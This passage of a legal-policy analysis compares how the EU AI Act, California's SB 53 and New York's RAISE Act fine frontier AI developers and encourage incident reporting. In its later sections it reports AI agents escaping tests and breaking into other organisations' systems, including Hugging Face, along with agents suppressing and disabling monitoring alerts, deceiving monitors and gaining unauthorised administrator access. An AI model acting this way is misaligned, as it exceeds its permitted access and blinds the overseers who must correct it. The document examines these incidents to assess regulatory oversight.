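Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Withdrawing a model has no such condition and only has to be necessary and appropriate. On paper, the Commission could therefore take a dangerous model off the market sooner than it could make the developer fix it. In practice, it would probably want an evaluation first, because a company that lost its main product would surely go to court.

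The AI Office may start what the Act calls a structured dialogue before requesting information, before demanding access to a model and before requesting a corrective measure. If, during the last of these dialogues, the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This process is very close to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but the dialogue is optional, so the Commission can skip it when a first failure would do too much harm.

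### Which failures to inform can lead to a fine

Article 101 caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's cap of 7% or €35 million is for prohibited practices, so it does not apply to a developer that fails to report an incident. One such prohibition, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, took effect on 2 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

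The lower cap covers every important way of keeping the Commission uninformed:

| Failure | Duty | Ground for a fine in Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Not notifying a model above the threshold | Article 52 | Infringing the Act |
| Not reporting a serious incident | Article 55 | Infringing the Act |
| Not answering a request for information | Article 91 | Named separately |
| Giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer | Article 91 | Named separately |
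| Refusing access for an evaluation | Article 92 | Named separately |

A developer can therefore be fined as much for a misleading answer as for an unsafe model. The Act sets a lower maximum for misleading answers from providers of AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, these providers risk up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover if they misinform a national authority. The difference makes sense because the Commission depends heavily on what a few model developers tell it.

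It is less clear whether the Commission could fine a developer for misleading statements made in an informal dialogue. Article 101 mentions misleading information in the same clause as formal requests, and a company could argue that the clause covers only answers to those requests. If that is right, the Commission has reason to send formal requests even to a company that talks freely.

To be fined, a company must also have acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that monitored its models properly and still missed an incident should therefore not be fined, which partly addresses Laube and Böhme's worry about punishing honest ignorance. A developer that never monitored its models might be negligent.

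Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel the fine, reduce it or increase it, so a company that appeals risks a larger fine.

### No stated discount for self-reporting

In setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the amount is proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the company made in a structured dialogue or under a code of practice. Article 101 does not mention self-reporting or cooperation.

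A company that reports its own breach early might pay a smaller fine, because the breach may have been shorter and the Commission might consider a heavy fine disproportionate. Signing the Code might also reduce the fine, although Article 101 doesn't specify by how much, and a signatory could claim that credit whether it reported the breach or the Commission discovered it. None of these reductions is guaranteed, so a company's lawyers couldn't rely on them when deciding whether to report.

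The effect on reporting depends on whether the incident reveals a breach. The hypothetical developer with a turnover of $20 billion again faces a $10 million cost of reporting. If it did nothing wrong before the incident, it can be fined only for failing to report. If that fine would be the full $600 million, reporting is cheaper once the chance of being discovered and fined exceeds about 1.7%. The Act is very good at getting companies to report incidents that reveal no breach, provided they believe the Commission would impose a large fine.

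The incentive to report is much weaker if the report would reveal that the company had skipped required safety work. Article 101 doesn't settle whether the 3% cap applies to each failure separately or to all of them together. If it applies separately, the company could face $600 million for the breach and another $600 million for failing to report it, and the break-even share is the 38% calculated earlier. If it applies to them together, a company facing the maximum fine for the breach risks no additional fine by hiding it, and the share falls to about 18%. The Commission would have to waive most of the fine to make reporting worthwhile, and it has not said that it would.

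For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the cap on fines is set at a minimum of €15 million, but this does little to strengthen small developers' weak incentive to report. A €15 million fine is 15% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million, but a one in five chance of paying it means an expected fine of only €3 million, much less than the assumed cost of a report.

The Commission can improve these incentives without changing the fines by making discovery more likely. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the AI Office has an anonymous whistleblower tool for people who work with developers of general-purpose models, such as engineers and contractors. They can answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain through the channel described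 in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The AI Office's general complaints tool is of little use here because it is not anonymous and does not cover complaints about model developers' duties.

### A year of duties without fines

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

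During the first year, the AI Office received information from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them about how they assessed and reduced risks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a published FAQ answer, the Commission described these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It said the dialogues would continue and perhaps intensify, and the AI Office might use its formal powers if the dialogues were not enough.

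Developers seem to have been comfortable with this. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents them before the authorities, recalls a "very cooperative" approach. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects companies to have used the time to prepare their documents and either sign the Code or find another way to comply.

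### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler dates them to 24 August 2026 and Mondaq to 29 August. The later date can't be right, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler's date is consistent with that report, and his firm works for the kind of company that received the requests.

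Some of the requests went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others concerned copyright and training data and, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

That number is doubtful. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said that about 10 companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. A Commission spokesman told Borak that more than 30 companies had received requests in all, which roughly matches her figures. Mondaq may have reported the total as the number of copyright requests.

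Mätzler reports that the documents carried the title "Simple request for information". In some other areas of EU law, and for certain AI systems under the Act, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91 has no such voluntary request, so a developer of a general-purpose model would be taking a big risk if it treated the title as permission not to answer.

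### Questions about the summer's incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), published on 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed that the two companies and several Chinese firms were among those that had received formal requests. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission contacted both companies again that month and asked whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU.

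The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查*, reported that the AI Office had found the companies' earlier voluntary explanations insufficient. If that is right, the Commission moved to binding questions because informal contact had failed, as its policy describes. However, the report is second-hand, and Bloomberg's account does not include this claim.

Both companies had replied by 24 November, about four months after they disclosed the incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Formal questions can establish what happened and whether a company told the truth, but at this pace they do little to stop an attack in progress.

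Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act contains exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules do not apply to research, testing or development.

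The Commission disagrees. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On this view, a developer has no duty to report a dangerous test unless the model escapes and affects that market. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could also show a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument would help the Commission because it concerns what the developers did before anything escaped.

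The dispute affects both reporting and fines. A company that doubts whether the Act applies may reasonably think it has nothing to report, and a fine is less likely when the duty is in doubt, even if the authority discovers everything.

### Did the threat of fines make companies cooperate?

The Commission argues that the rules are working. It claimed that they had already forced developers to hand over information, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier declined to give details, so outsiders cannot judge whether the information was new or useful.

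The copyright requests do show that a duty without enforcement did not make every company comply. After a year, at least about 20 companies had neither published a summary that the Act requires nor joined the dialogues. But nobody has published the number of companies that did comply, so their share of the industry is unknown. Some of the 20 may have had only older models, for which they had another year to comply, or may not have realised that the Act covered them.

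The effect of fines is hard to judge by comparing the first year, when developers had to notify but could not be fined, with the period after August 2026, when they could be. Companies knew from the beginning that fines were coming, and a summary still missing on 2 August 2026 would presumably count as a continuing breach. A developer that cooperated in the spring may therefore have done so because of the fines expected in the summer. The agents' break-ins also became public just before the powers took effect, and would probably have made companies more careful in dealing with regulators even without fines.

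The companies that joined the dialogues also differed from those that didn't. Joining is easier for a large developer with a European legal team and a reputation to protect than for a small foreign one. The participants' better record may be due more to these differences than to the dialogues.

The requests also don't show that cooperating earned any company lighter treatment. The copyright questions went to companies that had not taken part, which fits a strategy of rewarding those that did. But OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the Code and still received the safety questions. The AI Office probably chose recipients by how dangerous their models might be. Better evidence would be how many companies published their summaries after receiving a request, and how many of those that didn't later paid a fine.

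### Patience and its critics

The Commission has practical reasons to prefer dialogue. According to Soares, the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission asked for 38 more staff for enforcement. A contested fine against one large developer could occupy many of these staff for years, while a developer might fix a defective safety test within weeks after a technical discussion.

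The AI Office is also still learning how to evaluate the models. Virkkunen said that advanced models are increasingly difficult to evaluate and that the work takes expertise and time. The Commission therefore sent guidance on external evaluation along with its requests. It needs companies' help even to get access to the models. According to AFP, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders. A fine would not have removed that obstacle, because the US government had created it.

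Critics fear that if the Commission is patient, developers will come to expect no penalties. In a letter sent before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve", and argued that the regime's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She accepted that the AI Office has few staff, but said it should concentrate them on the handful of companies with the most capable models. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society was still pressing EU leaders to back full enforcement in November.

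The critics also suspect that the caution is partly political. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Most frontier developers are also American. Benifei wants the Commission to guarantee the AI Office political backing, operational independence and more technical staff.

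It seems premature to call the AI Office soft based on its first months. It sent binding questions within about three weeks of gaining the power to do so, and a serious fine needs evidence that will hold up in court. The Office also has no stated policy on self-reporting, which is harder to excuse because publishing one would take few staff and no evidence against anyone. Such a policy would help most while companies are still deciding how open to be.

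Corrective orders may matter more than fines. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected such orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a fine. This is a vendor's forecast, but a developer racing competitors may well lose more from a month off the market than from a percentage of last year's sales.

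Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek reported that neither company had been sanctioned.

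## California: incident reports, a million-dollar cap and the suit against OpenAI

California also relies on frontier developers to report on themselves, but its fines are much smaller than the European Union's. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI software. The claims reported so far are based on older laws that apply to all businesses.

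SB 53 followed SB 1047, a more ambitious bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 is based on their June 2025 report. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the new law as much narrower than the vetoed bill and its approach as "very light-touch", because it relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

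### What developers must publish and report

The Act (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the European threshold. Any company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that belongs to a technology group can therefore count as large, and a fast-growing independent company doesn't count as large until the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

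A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, protects the model's weights from theft, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using models internally. The Act leaves the choice of safeguards to the company, but the company must comply with whatever it has written. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

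Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. For a smaller developer, the report is mostly a product description that gives the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role outside evaluators played in them.

Other information goes privately to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and tell the Office about.

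All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police or a public safety agency instead of the Office. As under the European Code, both periods start only when the developer discovers the incident.

The report can be very brief. The Office's form must cover the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to, whereas signatories of the European Code must send regular updates and a final report. The Act gives the Office no power to demand further details or inspect the company. The Office must review the developer's report and may also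 review reports from members of the public.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, so journalists and competitors can't obtain them by request. This probably makes companies that fear leaks less reluctant to report. But the Office can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The Act doesn't stop the Attorney General from using a report in court, and it doesn't reduce the penalty for a company that reports its own breach. A careful lawyer would therefore treat each report as possible evidence against the client.

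### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition of a critical safety incident has four limbs, and three of them require somebody to have been hurt or damage on an enormous scale:

| Type of incident | What must happen | A serious case outside the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | A foreign intelligence service steals the weights but injures nobody |
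| Catastrophic harm | Harm results when a catastrophic risk materialises | A model's cyberattack costs hospitals $900 million but injures nobody |
| Loss of control | The developer or user loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Agents escape from a test and break into another company |
| Deception of the developer | A model uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | A model does the same in a test designed to elicit such behaviour |

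A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

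The definition leaves out most near misses, even though authorities can often learn the most from them. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network and leaves without changing anything, the developer may not have to report it. If the agent breaks in again and a patient dies, the developer has 15 days to report the death to the Office, but still has no clear duty to mention the earlier break-in.

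Only the deception category can trigger a report before anyone has been harmed. The developer must first notice the deception, which is difficult if the model is good at it, and then decide whether the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Reasonable engineers could disagree about this, so a company that prefers not to report can rely on one who thinks the risk hasn't changed.

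California's law covers models that a developer is still testing. The incident form includes a question about internal use, and the duty to report isn't restricted to models on the market. In the EU, on the Commission's reading, a dangerous test is reportable only if the model escapes and affects the EU market. In that case, a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is injured. An escaped agent that steals data could therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California. A model that deceives its developer without escaping could be reportable only in California.

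SB 53's section on whistleblowers also contains a broader definition of a critical safety incident. Under this definition, theft of a model's weights counts if it causes property damage, even if the model is below the computing threshold. But the definition only helps determine which employees the section protects, and doesn't add to what the company must report.

The section protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the Attorney General about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their complaints. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. These protections are the best way under the Act to discover an unreported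 incident, because the Office can't search for one itself.

### A penalty for large developers only

Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty applies only to large ones. A large developer can be liable for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

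A company with $400 million in revenue that trained a model above the threshold and concealed a fatal incident would break SB 53 but owe no penalty under it. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". That aim is sensible, but a company that has trained a model this large may be at the frontier, whatever its revenue.

The Attorney General may be able to close part of this gap with the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. LawAI, a legal research group, expects the state to use it to enforce another Californian law, which requires AI companies to disclose information about their training data and has no enforcement provision of its own. The same approach might work against a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident, since SB 53 expressly leaves other laws in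 force. The developer would argue that the legislature chose to penalise only large developers, and a court would have to decide.

The maximum penalty is small even for large developers. It is 0.2% of revenue for a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for the hypothetical developer with a turnover of $20 billion. California would have to prove 600 violations to match the $600 million that the EU could fine that developer for a single violation. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations and has no daily fine. A developer that misses the 15-day deadline may therefore face no larger fine for waiting another month to report, unless a court decides that the delay makes the violation more severe.

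A $1 million fine could still be enough to make developers file paperwork that does them no harm, because a confidential statement of a few paragraphs could easily cost less than the $200,000 expected penalty in the earlier example. The fine is much too small when a report would invite a lawsuit or delay a release, as reports of the worst incidents probably would.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

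The first public accusation under SB 53 was that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, not that it had failed to report an incident. In February 2026, OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and rated it a "high" cybersecurity risk under its published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI disputed the claim, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

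OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed out it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

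The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project also argued that a company with an unclear framework should clarify it before releasing a model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode had read the documents and didn't think they were ambiguous.

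Neither critic was neutral. Encode helped draft SB 53, and OpenAI had served subpoenas on both groups during its litigation with Elon Musk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI said it was looking for ties to Musk or to competitors, and the groups called the subpoenas intimidation. Readers can judge the complaint on its merits, whatever anyone's motives, because OpenAI published both the framework and the safety report.

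The complaint shows that the Act's publication duties can help outsiders find possible violations. A small organisation with no inside access to OpenAI found one in less than a week by comparing two public documents. The state didn't need an inspector, and OpenAI had to explain itself in public. Comparing documents wouldn't reveal an unreported incident, since there would be no report to check.

It also shows that a developer benefits from writing a vague framework. If the Attorney General must prove that a company broke its own rules, any ambiguity in them helps the company. The Act excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework, so OpenAI might be liable even if it sincerely misread its own rules. A company that had written weaker rules wouldn't need the exception. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described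 the law's minimum as adopting a safety plan of your choice, changing it as needed, and neither violating it nor lying about it.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety and transparency laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Such secrecy is normal for a prosecutor, but it left other developers without an official view on whether OpenAI's reading was acceptable.

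### From subpoena to lawsuit

The state responded much more forcefully to the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September 2026, served an investigative subpoena, a binding demand for information. His office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) and said the investigation also covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models.

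An attorney general doesn't need SB 53 to investigate in this way. Alabama's Steve Marshall cannot enforce Californian law, but he had issued a subpoena in August over the same attack (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

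IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. It also alleges a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing's potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value.

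Besides the Hugging Face hack, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they reached Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on these allegations.

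### The missing SB 53 claim

None of the main press accounts of the complaint mentions a claim under SB 53 or a report to the Office of Emergency Services. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) summarises the alleged violations as deficient safety procedures, disregard for public safety, testing a dangerous product without oversight, and misleading statements. A breach of SB 53 could still be part of the unfair-competition claim, since unfair-competition law covers unlawful practices. OpenAI may also have filed a confidential report that nobody has mentioned publicly.

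OpenAI may not have owed the Office a report about Hugging Face. The accounts of the complaint describe no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses from the attack, which leaves deception as the only possible ground for a duty to report. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the complaint does allege that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". To prove a reporting violation on that ground, the state would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI outside a test designed to elicit deception and in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

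OpenAI disclosed a better candidate in October. It had discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This was ordinary internal use, and suppressing alerts seems close to using deception to subvert the developer's monitoring. But OpenAI could argue that the agents had bypassed a control without deceiving anyone, or that the risk of catastrophe hadn't materially increased.

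The suit includes OpenAI's statement to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Some of these events may have been trivial, and they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury, or if the incident meets another part of the law's definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI could therefore have lost control 80 times without having to file a report.

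### Did OpenAI cooperate?

California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The figure of more than 80 losses of control was higher than the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly, but the state claims the company otherwise provided little information. Bonta's office also said OpenAI hadn't answered "detailed questions" about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

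OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and hadn't identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face one (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). He also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards.

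Both sides could be partly right. A company can give an authority several long briefings and still avoid its most important questions, and a prosecutor can call an answer inadequate because it came late or didn't help the case. The written questions and replies would help settle the matter, but they normally stay private during a subpoena investigation. If OpenAI had a critical safety incident, briefing the Attorney General also wouldn't satisfy the duty to report it to the Office of Emergency Services.

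The complaint about being singled out has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But an authority with limited staff has to choose which case to pursue first, and the one OpenAI regards as its most severe is a reasonable choice. It would be more worrying if California never investigated comparable conduct by the others, since developers might then conclude that disclosing the most gets a company sued.

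### What the older laws add

If the state wins, the court could do things that SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention:

| | SB 53 | The suit against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty per violation | Up to $1 million | $2,500 from each defendant |
| Profits from misconduct | No provision | The company could have to give them up |
| Changes to testing and monitoring | No provision for a court order | The state seeks injunctions |
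| What the state must show | A missing or defective document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a broken framework | Unfair, unlawful or deceptive conduct, or a public nuisance |

The $2,500 penalty applies to each violation, so the total could exceed $1 million, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against both named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be $400,000. In a hypothetical case where it instead counted one violation for each of a million customers who saw a misleading statement, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

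The state also wants disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits gained through the alleged misconduct. A penalty tied to profits is harder to treat as a routine expense than one with a fixed cap, but those profits would be hard to calculate. A dangerous test earns nothing directly, and the state would have to separate the profits that came from unsafe shortcuts or misleading promises from those OpenAI would have earned anyway.

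Court-ordered changes are probably the most useful remedy. The suit seeks to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an injunction would add the upper level that SB 53's enforcement pyramid lacks. A judge would still have to write an order precise enough to enforce but flexible enough to cover new models, and would need technical experts to check whether OpenAI had complied.

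Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could also lead to a fuller account of what happened. Myrow cautioned that this benefit may be lost if the parties settle before trial. For the state, discovery is much more powerful than SB 53's incident form because it can cover internal messages, logs and near misses, whether or not they meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

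But the state has to know about an incident before it can issue a subpoena or sue, and California knew about the Hugging Face attack because it was already public. SB 53 was supposed to make developers tell the state about hidden incidents, but it defines "incident" too narrowly to do so.

General law also gives developers less guidance. A company can learn from SB 53 that its framework must cover ten subjects or that a report is due in 15 days, but it can't look up how much monitoring will keep a judge from calling its testing a public nuisance. One advantage of vague law is that it is harder to plan around. A developer can stay outside SB 53 by keeping its training run below 10²⁶ operations, but it still may not mislead customers or let its agents hack other companies.

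### What the suit may do to reporting

California built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including incidents that the company had started to disclose voluntarily. If other developers' lawyers expect every admission to appear in a complaint, they may advise their clients to publish less and to answer questions only under subpoena. A win for California would increase the penalty for unsafe testing while the penalty for hiding a reportable incident stayed at $1 million, the combination that made silence attractive in the earlier calculations.

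The suit could also encourage disclosure. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and withholding information, as well as of testing dangerously, so a company might decide that full disclosure is its best protection. This is more plausible for incidents that outsiders are likely to discover, because a company that has already disclosed them is harder to accuse of deception. If only a few employees know about an incident, silence still looks safer, and SB 53 often permits it.

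The legislature could change these incentives while keeping the older laws. It could extend incident reporting to any loss of control that leads to unauthorised access to another party's system, and raise the penalty for concealing an incident. It could also promise lower penalties for the underlying breach to companies that report promptly, while leaving courts free to order changes. The promise would have to cover penalties under the Unfair Competition Law too, because a reduction in SB 53's penalty alone would save a company at most $1 million per violation.

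SB 53 already requires a yearly review of its definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update them. The Act doesn't ask the department to reconsider what counts as a critical safety incident.

From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the incidents it has reviewed. Developers could have lost control of their agents dozens of times in 2026 without a reportable incident, so even a count of zero for that year wouldn't show that they had broken the law.

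## Other laws: similar duties with larger, smaller or no fines

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's law, but they give developers less time to report incidents and set higher fines for repeat violations. Several American bills would fine developers for each day a violation lasts. South Korea sets very small fines, Japan sets none, and the White House has settled for a voluntary accord.

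### How New York's fines fell by 90%

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version let the state's Attorney General seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment has since cut these caps to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also limited the heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as California's.

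The cut was part of a political deal. After lobbying by the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling the bill back, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She agreed to sign the original bill, and in return legislators agreed to make her changes the following year. According to New York Law Journal (2025), she also pushed hard for lower penalties. Matching California was probably another motive, since the new cap for a first violation equals California's. Neither reason has much to do with how large a fine must be to make developers report.

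With the one in five chance of discovery assumed earlier, the expected cost of not reporting is $2 million under the original law's $10 million fine and $200,000 under the amended law's $1 million fine. The original law would therefore have given a developer reason to file a report that cost it $1 million, but the amended law doesn't. Neither fine would have been enough for the $10 million report in the earlier example.

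Lawyers disagree about whether the remaining fines are large. The New York Law Journal calls the stakes "modest", while Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the penalties lower "but still substantial". "Modest" seems more accurate, since only companies with more than $500 million in revenue can owe them.

### Three days to report

A developer in New York must report an incident within 72 hours. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describe this as a marked departure from California's 15 days. Fisher Phillips lists the deadline among the most contentious points in the negotiations. The deadline puts companies at risk because they may not understand an incident after three days, and the Attorney General can sue over false statements as well as missing reports.

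The 72-hour deadline may be less strict than it looks because, according to the governor's announcement, it runs from when the company determines that an incident has occurred. A slow investigation therefore delays the report, as it does under the European Code.

Developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay fees that fund its work. The office can write regulations and will publish annual reports on AI safety risks. A developer that doesn't file its required disclosures owes $1,000 a day, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). That is only $365,000 a year, but a small fine is much more likely to work for a missed filing than for a hidden incident, because the office should easily notice that a well-known company hasn't filed.

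New York lawmakers already want to raise the penalties again. Under a proposed RAISE Act 2.0, a developer would owe up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost a developer $90 million.

The proposal would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, so it would include companies that train very capable models before they have much revenue. A senior officer would have to certify the company's filings, which might make an executive less willing to leave a problem for a successor.

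### Illinois adds an auditor

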